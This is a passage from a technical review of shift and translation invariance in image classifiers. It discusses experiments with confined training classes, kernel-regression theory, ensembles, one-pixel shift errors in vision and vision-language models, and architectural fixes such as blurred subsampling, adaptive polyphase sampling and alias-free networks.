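The last row of the table shows that invariance to most classes does not extend to the rest. Results for the confined letters did not depend on whether one, ten, 20 or 25 other letters appeared everywhere.

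Biscione and Bowers conclude that a network needs pretraining on fully translated objects "for all classes". This can only mean all the classes in the pretraining data, because their networks later learned new digits at one location and then recognised them across the canvas. The evidence also covers only one network and one kind of image. Confining a class to limited locations during pretraining would probably do much less harm to a VGG16 with global average pooling (GAP), which in Blything and colleagues' tests needed no pretraining to recognise objects at new locations.

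### Why a new digit succeeds where a confined letter fails

Two VGG16 networks, both trained on letters all over the canvas, differed in whether they recognised classes outside the restricted location where they had learned them. The first learned the letters and then digits only at the left edge, and it recognised the digits almost everywhere. The second learned A to Y all over the canvas and Z only in one quadrant, and it did not recognise Z outside that quadrant. The obvious difference is that the first network learned the digits after the letters, while the second learned Z at the same time as the other letters.

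A likely explanation is that location predicts the class during joint training but not during the later fine-tuning. Suppose that every class has the same number of images and that the letters are spread evenly over the area available to them. The share of training images that show the class then depends on the place as follows:

| Class | Where it appears | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| A digit learned at the left edge after pretraining | 10% | No images at all |
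| Z in one quadrant, with A to Y everywhere | 14% | 0% |
| A letter in one of nine areas | 50% | 0% |

Each training image raises the score of the correct letter and lowers the scores of the others. Z never appears outside its quadrant, so every image of A to Y there lowers the score for Z at that location, and no image of Z raises it. This doesn't happen with the digits. All ten appear at the left edge, so position doesn't indicate which digit is shown, and no image elsewhere lowers any digit's score.

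This is an inference, because Biscione and Bowers point out the difference in timing but did not test what causes the difference in results. The best evidence for it is that their network partially recognised letters in a quadrant that had been blank, but failed when other letters had occupied it. Kayhan and van Gemert's results with red and green blocks also fit, since their networks relied on location when it revealed the class.

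Never showing a class at a location seems to harm recognition there much more than showing it rarely. When only A appeared everywhere and the other 25 letters stayed in the upper right quadrant, about one in a hundred images in that quadrant showed an A. The network still recognised A almost perfectly over the whole canvas.

But location cannot be the whole explanation. When a VGG16 with no earlier training learns digits at the left edge, location doesn't help it tell them apart either, yet it fails everywhere else. The network that learned its letters in nine separate areas also fails everywhere else. Fine-tuning with an uninformative location can preserve invariance the network already has, but earlier training must first create that invariance by showing the same class at different locations.

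One way to separate the effects of location and timing would be to pretrain VGG16 on the letters A to Y all over the canvas, then continue training on the same images plus Z in one quadrant. If the location explanation is right, the network should fail to recognise Z elsewhere despite its pretraining, but it should succeed if timing matters instead. Another option is to give the confined classes a separate output layer, so that images of the other letters never lower their scores.

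### A theory of partly observed transformations

Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, studied the same situation mathematically. In their training data, some classes appear in every transformed version, such as every rotation, while another class lacks some versions. They asked when a network would classify the missing versions correctly.

Their starting point is a known simplification. In an extremely wide network, with suitably scaled starting weights, each weight barely moves during training. The network's measure of how similar two images are, known as its kernel, then stays fixed. Training on squared errors becomes equivalent to kernel regression, in which the output for a new image *x* is

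output(*x*) = Σ *w*ᵢ *k*(*x*, *x*ᵢ).

Here *k*(*x*, *x*ᵢ) is the similarity between *x* and the training image *x*ᵢ, and the numbers *w*ᵢ make the outputs for the training images correct. The output for a new image depends on which training images it resembles, as measured by the architecture's *k*.

The smallest useful case has two objects, A and B, at two positions. The label is +1 for A and −1 for B. Let *b* be the similarity between an object and its own shifted copy, and *a* the similarity between the two different objects, which for simplicity is the same at both positions. The similarities form this matrix:

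| | A left | B left | A right | B right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A left | 1 | *a* | *b* | *a* |
| B left | *a* | 1 | *a* | *b* |
| A right | *b* | *a* | 1 | *a* |
| B right | *a* | *b* | *a* | 1 |

Each row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front. This makes the matrix circulant. It has this form because the similarity between two images depends only on how many steps apart they are. Longer series of positions or rotations give larger circulant matrices.

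A circulant matrix has a convenient property. If one multiplies it by a regular wave, the result is the same wave times a number, the eigenvalue λ of that wave. For the matrix above, the eigenvalues are:

- 1 + 2*a* + *b* for the constant pattern (+ + + +)
- 1 − *b*, twice, for the patterns that give one object opposite signs at its two positions and the other object zero
- 1 − 2*a* + *b* for the alternating pattern (+ − + −)

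The alternating pattern is exactly the list of labels, since A and B take turns.

Now leave out "A right" and predict its label from the other three images. Write the prediction as 1 − ε, so that ε is the error. Kernel regression chooses the missing value that makes the full list of labels *y* most plausible under the similarity matrix *K*, which means making *y*ᵀ*K*⁻¹*y* as small as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives the error as one entry of *K*⁻¹*y* divided by one diagonal entry of *K*⁻¹, where *y* now holds the true labels. Because *y* is the alternating wave, *K*⁻¹ simply divides it by λ(alternating). The diagonal entries of *K*⁻¹ are all equal in a circulant matrix, so each is the average of 1/λ over all the waves. The result is what Perin and Deny call the spectral error:

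ε = (1/λ(alternating)) / (average of 1/λ).

An error of 0 is a perfect prediction. Below 1, the prediction still has the right sign, so the network picks the right class. Above 1, it picks the wrong one. Some values for the small case:

| Situation | *b* | *a* | Error ε | Prediction for "A right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shifted copy looks very different to the network | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.32 | −0.32 (wrong) |
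| The same, but the two objects have nothing in common | 0.1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 (barely right) |
| A shifted copy looks fairly similar | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.47 (right) |
| A shifted copy looks identical | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 (perfect) |

In the first row, for example, the eigenvalues are 1.5, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7. The average of their inverses is 1.079, and (1/0.7)/1.079 = 1.32.

The table contains both ways a network can succeed in Perin and Deny's theory. The first is class separation, where the error shrinks as A and B become less alike. The second is dense sampling, where the training images include many small steps of the transformation, so the missing version closely resembles its neighbours and the network can interpolate between them. Neither requires the network to learn from B's move from left to right that A could move the same way.

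### The puzzle in miniature

We can also use the small case to test the location explanation if we make the similarities slightly more realistic. On a black canvas, two different objects share some bright pixels when they are at the same position and none when they are at different positions. We therefore set the similarity between A and B to 0.4 at the same position and 0 at different positions, and keep *b* at 0.1.

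| Training images | Prediction for "A right" |
|---|---|
| A left, B left | 0.17 (right) |
| A left, B left, B right | −0.17 (wrong) |

The kernel is the same in both rows. When both objects appear only on the left, the slight resemblance between A and its shifted copy is enough to give the right answer. Adding B on the right makes the answer wrong, because "A right" resembles "B right" more than it resembles "A left". This matches the difference between the digits and the confined letters, but a calculation on three images does not show that VGG16 fails for the same reason.

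### Rotated digits

Perin and Deny tested the problem on MNIST digits rotated in equal steps. With eight angles, for example, each digit appeared at every multiple of 45 degrees. They left all the upright images of one class, such as the fives, out of the training set and kept the other nine classes at every angle. They repeated this for each digit, using three ordinary architectures: a fully connected network, a CNN with fully connected final layers, and a small vision transformer.

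With eight angles, all three networks did well on new images of the kinds they had trained on but considerably worse on the missing upright digits. Training for more than 1,000 rounds did not help. Accuracy improved gradually with the number of angles, without the sudden jump one might expect if a network had learned the general rule. With enough angles, the networks classified the missing digits correctly.

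This result matches the one for the confined letters and is ambiguous in the same way. No upright training image showed a five, so the network could have learned to rule out a five whenever a digit was upright. The experiment cannot distinguish that shortcut from an inability to transfer what was learned about rotation from one class to another.

Real digits also violate the formula's assumptions. Two digits are not equally similar at neighbouring angles, so the similarity matrix is not exactly circulant. Perin and Deny made it circulant by averaging along its diagonals, a step they admit has no justification in advance. The formula still tracked the exact kernel error across pairs of digits, and roughly tracked the errors of an ordinary trained network with one hidden layer. For all ten classes, they combined the predictions for pairs of images and compared the result with a trained network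 with two hidden layers. Predicted and actual accuracy rose similarly as they added angles. This comparison used only 13 original images per class because the calculation required so much computation.

### What the theory grants to convolution

Perin and Deny then applied the theory to a simple CNN with circular padding and a stride of one. For circular shifts, the final stage decides the outcome:

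- With a fully connected final layer, the similarity between an image and its shifted copy is generally below 1. In the extreme case of a single bright pixel, shifts larger than the filter bring it down to zero. The network has no guarantee of recognising a missing position.
- With GAP, an image and its shifted copies are identical to the network. This is the last row of the table for the small case, where *b* = 1. The eigenvalue 1 − *b* is then zero, its inverse grows without limit, and the error disappears.

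Experiments on MNIST digits shifted sideways with wrap-around confirmed both predictions. The fully connected version did not generalise well to the missing position, while the GAP version made no error beyond numerical rounding. The GAP version also had low error for rotations, but this is not guaranteed because convolution does not build them in.

Perin and Deny's conclusion that conventional networks have no mechanism to learn symmetries their architecture lacks is too strong for CNNs in general, because their theory assumes a kernel that never changes. Pretraining is useful because it changes the network's similarities, as the rise in Biscione and Bowers's invariance metric after pretraining shows. In terms of the small case, pretraining had raised *b* relative to *a*, which moves a network from the top of the table towards the bottom.

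Perin and Deny acknowledge that networks whose features change substantially during training might learn symmetries in some cases, and that other datasets or starting weights might also change the result. Their theory is best read as describing networks that generalize using only the similarities they assign to inputs before training.

### Transfer from large classes to small ones

Even if a class isn't restricted to one location, it can have too few examples to include every transformation. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, tested whether networks transfer invariance from large classes to small ones. They removed images from Kuzushiji-49, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters, leaving 7,864 training images, with 4,828 in the largest class and five in the smallest.

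This dataset had three versions. In one, every image was rotated by a random angle. In another, the brightness of the background varied, and in the third, the strokes were made thicker or thinner. Each training image was changed once, at random, and then stayed the same throughout training. The small classes therefore contained only a handful of variations, while the largest contained thousands.

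To measure invariance, Zhou and colleagues compared the class probabilities *p* for an image with the probabilities *q* for a transformed copy, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D*(*p*, *q*) = Σ *p*ⱼ log(*p*ⱼ/*q*ⱼ).

The divergence is zero if the probabilities are identical. If a two-class network's probabilities go from 90 and 10 percent to 60 and 40 percent, it is about 0.23. Averaging the divergence over many images and transformations gives a score for each class.

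For all three transformations, the networks were less invariant on smaller classes. The team repeated the experiment with 30 different orderings of the classes, so the difficulty of particular characters does not explain the trend. Showing the small classes more often later in training helped somewhat but left a clear gap, since repeating five images adds no new angles.

In a further control, Zhou and colleagues gave every class the same number of original images and varied only how many transformed versions each class had, and the trend remained. The networks had to be trained on the variations in each class, because what they learned from one class did not simply carry over to another.

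This result complicates the location explanation, because the angles were random in every class and so, on average, did not help identify the character. Transfer can therefore fail without a systematic shortcut. But the failure was milder than with the confined letters. Invariance was weaker in smaller classes, whereas VGG16 never recognised a confined letter outside its quadrant. These results may mean that networks transfer invariance poorly between classes in joint training, and that the problem is worse when a location rules out a class. Zhou and colleagues did not test shifts, so this comparison assumes that shifts behave like the three transformations they tested.

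To fix this, they trained a second network to imitate the variations in the data without giving it class labels, and then applied those variations to the small classes. This made classifiers more invariant on the small classes and more accurate. Shifts don't require a second network, because a few lines of code can move an image.

### What full augmentation guarantees

The safest training data therefore include every class at every location. A single network trained on such data will still not be exactly invariant, but the average of many such networks can be.

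Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, proved this for ensembles, which are sets of networks that start from different random weights and whose outputs one averages. Their proof uses the same kernel as Perin and Deny's theory. For invariance, it comes down to three steps:

1. Transforming two images in the same way does not change their similarity, so *k*(*Tx*, *x*ᵢ) = *k*(*x*, *T*⁻¹*x*ᵢ).
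2. If the training set contains every transformed version of every image, then *T*⁻¹*x*ᵢ is also in the training set, with the same label.
3. Transforming the test image therefore only reshuffles the terms of the sum that gives the output, and the total stays the same.

(In a CNN with spatial outputs, the first step has more details to track.) Confining a class matters in the second step because, if Z appears in only one quadrant, some of the shifted copies are missing and the sum changes.

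The guarantee holds at any point in training and for any input, including images unlike the training data. It requires infinitely wide networks and an infinitely large ensemble, but Gerken and Kessel found that finite ensembles of finite networks come close. They trained on pictures of clothing in 16 orientations and tested on handwritten digits. On average, an ensemble of 100 CNNs gave 15.2 of the 16 orientations the same label as the unrotated digit. A single network trained with augmentation, with roughly as many parameters as the whole ensemble, averaged 12.8.

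Nordenfors and Flinth (2024), in *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation*, showed that the networks need not be infinitely wide, and that random augmentation during ordinary training is enough. Every network has equally likely counterparts. Suppose one set of starting weights leads to a network that scores an object 3 on the left and 1 on the right. If the random starting weights favour neither side, a network with scores of 1 and 3 is just as likely. Training on data that favour neither side keeps the two equally likely, so the average over networks is 2 on both sides.

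Their theorem has two main conditions. The distribution of starting weights must be unaffected by the transformation, and so must the set of layers that the architecture allows. They tested the second condition with filters whose shape either did or did not stay the same under quarter turns. Ensembles of 1,000 small CNNs trained on rotated digits gave the following results, where 4 means that all four orientations of an image received the same label:

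| Filters | Digits | Photographs unlike the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 3.97 | 3.89 |
| Asymmetric, with symmetric starting weights | 3.96 | 3.82 |
| Asymmetric, with ordinary starting weights | 3.91 | 3.66 |

Violating the conditions did surprisingly little damage, which Nordenfors and Flinth could only partly explain.

Both teams tested rotations. The theorems also cover circular shifts in principle, but ordinary CNNs probably don't meet the conditions exactly because they use strides and zero padding. The theorems don't cover crop shifts, because these replace part of the image.

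In *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023) trained fully connected networks on MNIST without the nines, shifting each digit sideways to one of three positions, with wrap-around. One version had invariance to these shifts built in, another learned it from augmentation, and a third was also penalized whenever its class scores differed between positions.

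| Network | Accuracy | Change in class scores after a shift | Agreement on which pixels matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance built in | 96.6% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Augmentation only | 96.2% | 50.8 | 0.57 |
| Augmentation and penalty | 93.1% | 0.01 | 0.95 |

The third column shows the average of half the squared distance between the scores. For the last column, the team mapped which pixels most affected the output, moved that map back to the original position, and compared it with the map for the unshifted digit. A value of 1 means the two maps agree fully.

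Augmentation matched the accuracy of built-in invariance to within half a percentage point, but the network computed its answers differently at each position. Moskalev and colleagues report that such learned invariance deteriorates rapidly when the input data change. The penalty largely fixed the scores but lowered accuracy by about three points. They attribute this drop to the penalty making the network less sensitive to all changes, including useful ones.

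These networks had no convolution, so they had to learn features separately at each position. VGG16 applies the same filters everywhere, so pretraining mainly has to train the later layers to respond the same way to a feature wherever it appears. That may be why its invariance carried over so well to new digits. The invariance was still incomplete, and high accuracy at every trained location is weak evidence that a network will recognize unfamiliar objects regardless of location.

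### Choosing the data

If a class is available at only one location and its images cannot be shifted in software, the digit results suggest training first on classes that appear at different locations, then adding the restricted classes, with all of them at the same location.

The table gives the invariance to expect from a network like VGG16, which has no architectural guarantee, unless a row says otherwise.

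| Training data | Invariance to expect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| All classes at one location, no pretraining | None beyond the trained location | Biscione and Bowers, five datasets |
| Each class in its own area, together filling the canvas | Recognition in each class's own area only, and no online invariance for new classes | Biscione and Bowers, letters and digits |
| All classes in most of the canvas, the rest empty | Trained invariance in the covered part, partial recognition in the empty part | Biscione and Bowers, letters and digits |
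| Some classes everywhere, others in one area | Trained invariance for the widespread classes, none for the confined ones outside their area | Biscione and Bowers, letters; Perin and Deny, rotations |
| All classes at random locations, some with very few images | Weaker invariance for the small classes | Zhou and colleagues, other transformations |
| All classes everywhere | Trained invariance for all of them, though internal activations may still vary | Biscione and Bowers; Moskalev and colleagues |
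| All classes everywhere, then new classes at one location | Online invariance for the new classes, unless fine-tuning destroys it | Biscione and Bowers, five datasets and letters |
| All classes everywhere, with the outputs of many networks averaged | Close to exact invariance, even for unfamiliar images | Gerken and Kessel; Nordenfors and Flinth, tested on rotations |
| Any of these, with GAP, circular padding and no strides above one | Exact invariance to circular shifts for every class | Perin and Deny, proof and digits |

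## Small shifts: large training sets and changed architectures

Shifting a photograph by one pixel can change the class a network predicts, even if the network was trained on every class at every location. Larger training sets make such errors rarer but have not removed them. Changed architectures can remove them completely for circular shifts, but not for the crop shifts that a moving camera produces.

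### Why random cropping does not prevent one-pixel errors

Azulay and Weiss tested one-pixel changes on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They moved crops, moved shrunken copies on a background that was either black or filled in from nearby pixels, and enlarged shrunken copies by one pixel. People could not see the difference, but in the worst cases a network's top answer changed almost 30 percent of the time.

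The rate differed even between two trained copies of the same architecture, ResNet-50. For one software library's copy, it was 6 percent with crops and 20 percent with pictures on a black background. For another library's copy, it was 14 and 29 percent.

These errors are surprising because random cropping shows a network each training photograph at many positions, and crops one pixel apart are equally likely. Azulay and Weiss argue that a network can achieve low training error by becoming invariant only for the training photographs. The training error does not measure how the network treats other images, so its invariance extends only to images that resemble the ones it has seen.

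ImageNet makes this worse because photographers tend to frame their subjects in similar ways. Azulay and Weiss marked the eyes in its pictures of Tibetan terriers and found that nearly all the pictures were centred close-ups of the face. A network can learn to handle small shifts of such close-ups and still fail on a terrier photographed from far away.

To test the argument, they compared each test photograph with its ten most similar training photographs, measuring similarity by ResNet-50's activations. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the answer for photographs with close matches, but it changed the answer nearly 30 percent of the time for the least typical ones, even though the test used the same kind of crop as the training. The average change in the network's confidence rose in the same way, so near-ties between two classes do not explain the result.

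An experiment on CIFAR-10 supports the same conclusion more directly. Azulay and Weiss trained one ResNet-50 without augmentation, one on pictures randomly shrunk and moved on a black background, and one on pictures randomly enlarged and cropped. Each kind of augmentation reduced one-pixel errors mainly for pictures within the range of sizes it covered.

This is compatible with the results of Biscione and Bowers, whose VGG16 learned letters all over the canvas and then recognised new digits almost everywhere. They measured accuracy on ten simple classes, at positions ten or more pixels apart. A network can recognise 97 percent of the digits across a canvas and still misclassify some of them after a shift of one pixel.

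### Very large training sets

If networks are invariant only for familiar images, a large enough training set might make them invariant for nearly every image. Gunasekar suggested in 2022 that robustness to shifts might come from the size of the dataset. Shifman and Weiss tested this in 2024 by comparing networks trained only on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million images, with two networks trained on very large collections. OpenCLIP learned from two billion captioned pictures, and DINOv2 learned from unlabelled photographs.

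The test used 1,000 photographs in which the object stayed fully visible in every crop. The table gives adversarial robustness, which is the percentage of photographs for which the output stayed the same under every crop shift up to the stated size. In the last four columns, the output is the most similar image among 1,300 of the same class.

| Network | Label, 1 pixel | 3 | 5 | 9 | Image search, 1 pixel | 3 | 5 | 9 |
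|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86 | 78 | 74 | 70 | 46 | 25 | 17 | 10 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 90 | 82 | 79 | 75 | 59 | 38 | 29 | 21 |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 94 | 90 | 88 | 86 | 66 | 46 | 37 | 29 |
| OpenCLIP | 85 | 75 | 69 | 65 | 57 | 35 | 28 | 22 |
| DINOv2 | 93 | 89 | 86 | 84 | 62 | 41 | 33 | 27 |

The very large training sets brought no clear advantage. ConvNeXt-Large, trained on ImageNet alone, did slightly better than DINOv2 and clearly better than OpenCLIP. The networks also differ in design and size, so the table cannot isolate the effect of the data, but it does refute the hope that billions of images are enough. (OpenCLIP's label scores are a little unfair to it, because its labels came from a vote among similar images and not from a trained classifier.)

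A random shift does much less harm than the worst-case shift. With a random shift of up to nine pixels, DINOv2's label stayed the same 96 percent of the time and its search result stayed the same 75 percent of the time.

### Why labels are steadier than representations

DINOv2 gave the same label under every one-pixel shift for 93 percent of the photographs, but it returned the same search result for only 62 percent. Both outputs are computed from the same list of numbers, the network's representation of the image, but it generally takes a smaller change in those numbers to change the search result than to change the label.

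A network could represent each image with a single number, labeling everything below 50 a dog and everything above 50 a cat. If a photograph of a dog is at 19.9 and the nearest other dogs are at 19 and 21, the search returns the dog at 19. If a one-pixel shift moves the photograph to 20.2, the search returns the dog at 21 instead. The label would change only if the photograph moved about another 30 units.

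The search chooses among 1,300 similar images, so many such boundaries lie close together. Training also pushes the labels of different crops to agree, but it does nothing similar for the details that distinguish one dog from another. A stable representation guarantees a stable label, but the label can also stay the same when the representation changes.

The image search is therefore a sensitive test, so a different result does not prove that the representation changed much. Some changes are large, though. Shifman and Weiss show that DINOv2's confidence in the correct label for a photograph of a golf ball rises and falls sharply as the crop moves sideways by a few pixels.

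The label scores are relevant to someone who needs only the label, but anyone who uses the representation for image search or as input to another program should expect the lower scores.

### Newer models, 2025 and 2026

Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, tested vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. They shifted images left or right by 4, 8, 12 or 16 pixels, with wrap-around, and used questions with short, fixed answers such as "yes" or "no".

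| Model | Answers that changed | Images with at least one changed answer |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4% | 11% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 5% | 14% |
| InternVL | 5% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 8% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 19% |

The last two rows come from a smaller test of 560 images. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answered that a picture showed two monarch butterflies, then answered that it did not after a shift of two pixels. Its confidence varied widely from one shift to the next, so the change was not due to a near-tie between the two answers. The team also found that models were far more often right about images on which their answers stayed the same across all the small changes tested, so an unstable answer is a useful warning sign even when the correct answer is unknown.

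Wani, Suglia and colleagues found almost the same rates for the newer Qwen3-VL-2B in *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026). Circular shifts changed 6 percent of its answers, and 17 percent of the images had at least one changed answer. Accuracy fell by less than 0.3 percentage points because the gains nearly offset the losses. Of 27,944 shifted images, 694 went from a right answer to a wrong one and 618 went from wrong to right.

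Larger models in the same families were generally more accurate but no more stable. For example, at least one kind of change affected 47 percent of the images for Gemma-3-4B and 67 percent for Gemma-3-12B. These figures combine shifts with rotation, rescaling and text written over the picture, so they do not show how model size affects stability under shifts alone.

Wani and colleagues also found that a shift moved the representation, on average, by only about 4 percent of the distance between two unrelated images. This fits with the poor search results of Shifman and Weiss, since a small movement is enough to change which of many similar images is nearest. Wani and colleagues' warning that the representation can change greatly while the answer stays the same therefore applies mainly to text overlays, where the figure was 78 percent.

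All of these models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, which may do better. But the results provide no evidence that the problem disappears as models and datasets grow.

### Blurring before subsampling

Subsampling causes many of these errors because a shift changes which values a layer keeps. The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur the signal before subsampling. Designers of neural networks had mostly stopped doing this because max pooling gave better accuracy than averaging, which blurs. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) showed that a network can combine max pooling with blurring if it takes the maximum at every position, blurs the result, and then subsamples.

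Zhang's example is a row of eight numbers with wrap-around. The table adds adaptive polyphase sampling (Chaman and Dokmanić's method) and a ReLU after each remedy.

| | Original | Shifted one place | Sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 | 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 | 4 and 4 |
| Maximum of each neighbouring pair | 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 | 1 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 | 6 and 6 |
| Ordinary subsampling | 0 1 0 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 2 and 4 |
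| Blur, then subsampling | 0.5 1 0.5 1 | 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75 | 3 and 3 |
| The same, after subtracting 0.8 and a ReLU | 0 0.2 0 0.2 | 0 0 0 0 | 0.4 and 0 |
| Adaptive polyphase sampling | 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 4 and 4 |
| The same, after subtracting 0.8 and a ReLU | 0.2 0.2 0.2 0.2 | 0.2 0.2 0.2 0.2 | 0.8 and 0.8 |

The blur replaces each value with the sum of a quarter of its left neighbour, half of itself and a quarter of its right neighbour. The two rows then have equal sums, so global average pooling (GAP) would give the same result for both. Their values still differ, so a later ReLU can make the sums unequal again, as Azulay and Weiss pointed out.

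Blurring before subsampling helps a little and adds little computation. On ImageNet, blurs two, three and five pixels wide raised the consistency of ResNet-50 by 0.8, 1.7 and 2.1 percentage points. Doubling the number of layers raised it by only 0.6. Accuracy also rose, by 0.7 to 0.9 points, although a blur might be expected to destroy useful detail. The extra computation comes from strided convolutions, which must now run at every position before the blur, so Zhang left the first strided convolution of several networks unchanged.

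Azulay and Weiss ran their own tests on Zhang's blurred networks. Shifting a small picture on a black background by one pixel still changed the answer about 15 percent of the time. With crops, the rate reached 20 percent for the least typical photographs. Like augmentation, blurring therefore works less well on images unlike those in the training set.

### Adaptive polyphase sampling

The last rows of the table show why Chaman and Dokmanić's method does better. Their layer keeps whichever candidate set of positions (polyphase component) has the larger sum of squares, which here is 1 1 1 1 both times. Because the outputs are exactly the same, no later ReLU can make them differ.

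The kept values may also move along the row, but GAP ignores this movement. In two dimensions, a stride of *s* gives *s*² candidate sets, so a stride of two gives four. The layer applies the same choice to all its feature maps so they stay aligned.

The method can fail if two candidates tie. For example, the row 5 3 0 4 0 0 0 0 splits into 5 0 0 0 and 3 4 0 0, which both have a sum of squares of 25. A program that breaks ties by taking the first set would keep 5 0 0 0, which sums to 5. After the row shifts right by one place, it would keep 0 3 4 0, which sums to 7. Chaman and Dokmanić argue that exact ties practically never occur in real feature maps, and their perfect scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet support this.

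The method guarantees invariance but not ordinary equivariance. *Truly shift-equivariant convolutional neural networks with adaptive polyphase upsampling* (2021) points out that how far the output moves depends on which set the layer kept. This is harmless for classification, but a program that must mark an object's position needs a matching layer to put the values back in the right places. The learned version of the method, from *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, includes such a layer. It also raised the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-18 from 67.6 to 69.1 percent.

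### Gaussian-Hermite sampling

A newer method, described in *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak, 2026), goes further and keeps the output still when the input shifts. Its layer uses the position of the largest value in a feature map as the starting point. On a ring, 0 0 5 2 0 0 0 0 and 0 0 0 0 5 2 0 0 both become 5 2 0 0 0 0 0 0 when read from the 5. The layer then describes the map as a sum of smooth waves of increasing fineness (Gaussian-Hermite polynomials), leaves out the finest ones, which also blurs the map, and rebuilds a smaller map from the rest.

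Since the starting point moves with the content, every circular shift gives the same small map. The network is then invariant from this layer onwards, even without GAP. However, the output no longer contains the object's position, so the method suits classification better than locating objects.

Singh and colleagues compared four ways of subsampling in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The times cover only the subsampling step, on small batches of 32 by 32 pixel images.

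| Subsampling | Consistency | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max pooling | 90.9% | 92.0% | 0.27 ms |
| Blur | 98.1% | 94.3% | 0.41 ms |
| Adaptive polyphase, with blur | 100% | 94.5% | 2.56 ms |
| Gaussian-Hermite | 100% | 95.5% | 2.71 ms |

The gain in accuracy over adaptive polyphase sampling was smaller for the other three networks tested, and one showed no gain. All the tests used images of at most 32 by 32 pixels, and Singh and colleagues say the method's main limitation is its computational demands on large feature maps. In their abstract they write of "arbitrary spatial shifts", but their proof covers only shifts with wrap-around.

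### Alias-free networks

The methods described so far guarantee nothing for half-pixel shifts. Alias-free networks treat each feature map as samples of a smooth, continuous signal and try to ensure that no layer creates finer detail than its grid can represent. Before subsampling, they remove all frequencies that the coarser grid could not represent.

The activation functions are the harder part, because no grid is fine enough for the sharp corners that a ReLU creates. A polynomial adds only a limited amount of detail. Squaring a wave, for instance, at most doubles its frequency:

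cos²(*ωt*) = ½ + ½ cos(2*ωt*).

A network can move to a grid twice as fine, square the values without aliasing, remove the new high frequencies and return to the original grid. In 2023, Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry used this principle to build a convolutional network from ConvNeXt-Tiny. The network is invariant to circular shifts of any distance, including fractions of a pixel.

*Alias-Free ViT* (2025) applies the idea to a vision transformer. Ordinary attention layers, which let different parts of an image influence one another, are not equivariant to shifts by single pixels. The new model's attention layers instead compare whole feature maps by multiplying them position by position and summing the products. A circular shift changes only the order of the products, so the total stays the same.

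The paper compares three versions of one transformer on ImageNet, with random circular shifts:

| Version | Accuracy | Consistency, whole pixels | Consistency, half pixels | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 69 hours |
| Adaptive polyphase sampling | 81.3% | 100.0% | 94.0% | 98 hours |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 487 hours |

The alias-free version is not exactly invariant because it uses a standard smooth activation function. A polynomial activation would have made it exactly invariant but significantly less accurate. The remaining error is small. The main drawback is training time, which was seven times as long as for the standard version, mostly because of the repeated resampling between grids.

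### Why a circular guarantee does not cover crop shifts

The proofs for all these methods assume circular shifts, which only rearrange pixels and so do not change a sum, a largest value or a set of candidates. A crop shift brings in new pixels, so the proofs do not apply to it.

The damage can spread well beyond the new pixels. Take a scene with the brightness values 1 2 1 2 1 2 1 2 4, seen through a window eight pixels wide, and apply adaptive polyphase sampling:

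| | Window | Candidates | Sums of squares | Kept | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 2 1 2 1 2 1 2 | 1 1 1 1 and 2 2 2 2 | 4 and 16 | 2 2 2 2 | 2 |
| Circular shift | 2 1 2 1 2 1 2 1 | 2 2 2 2 and 1 1 1 1 | 16 and 4 | 2 2 2 2 | 2 |
| Crop shift | 2 1 2 1 2 1 2 4 | 2 2 2 2 and 1 1 1 4 | 16 and 19 | 1 1 1 4 | 1.75 |

A single bright pixel at the edge switches the choice to the other set, which changes every kept value. Gaussian-Hermite sampling looks even more vulnerable to this, because a new pixel would become the starting point for the whole map if it were the brightest. Singh and colleagues did not test this.

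Still, a guarantee for circular shifts usually helps with crop shifts too. Chaman and Dokmanić report that their networks remained more robust than the alternatives with ordinary padding and random crops. In Shifman and Weiss's test, the 2023 alias-free network kept its search result under every one-pixel crop shift for 90 percent of the photographs, compared with 59 percent for the standard ConvNeXt-Tiny. For shifts of up to nine pixels, the figures were 55 and 21 percent. The alias-free transformer was also more robust to crop shifts of up to six pixels than its standard and polyphase versions.

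### Choosing the crop before classification

Shifman and Weiss handle crop shifts outside the network. Their method scores every possible smaller crop of an image and passes only the highest-scoring one to the classifier. If two slightly shifted photographs have the same highest-scoring crop, the classifier receives identical pixels and must give identical outputs.

The only requirement is that the score dep ​end solely on the pixels in the crop, so that a crop gets the same score in both photographs. The score does not have to locate the object, so even one based on a fixed random pattern works. Another version uses a simple filter that responds to bright or dark blobs.

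The guarantee comes from counting. In an image 224 pixels wide, a crop 140 pixels wide can start at 224 − 140 + 1 = 85 positions in each direction. If the image can move by up to Δ pixels, all its shifted versions together contain (85 + 2Δ)² different crops, of which (85 − 2Δ)² appear in every version. If the highest score of all belongs to one of these shared crops, every version yields the same crop. With a score that behaves randomly, the chance of this is

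((85 − 2Δ)/(85 + 2Δ))².

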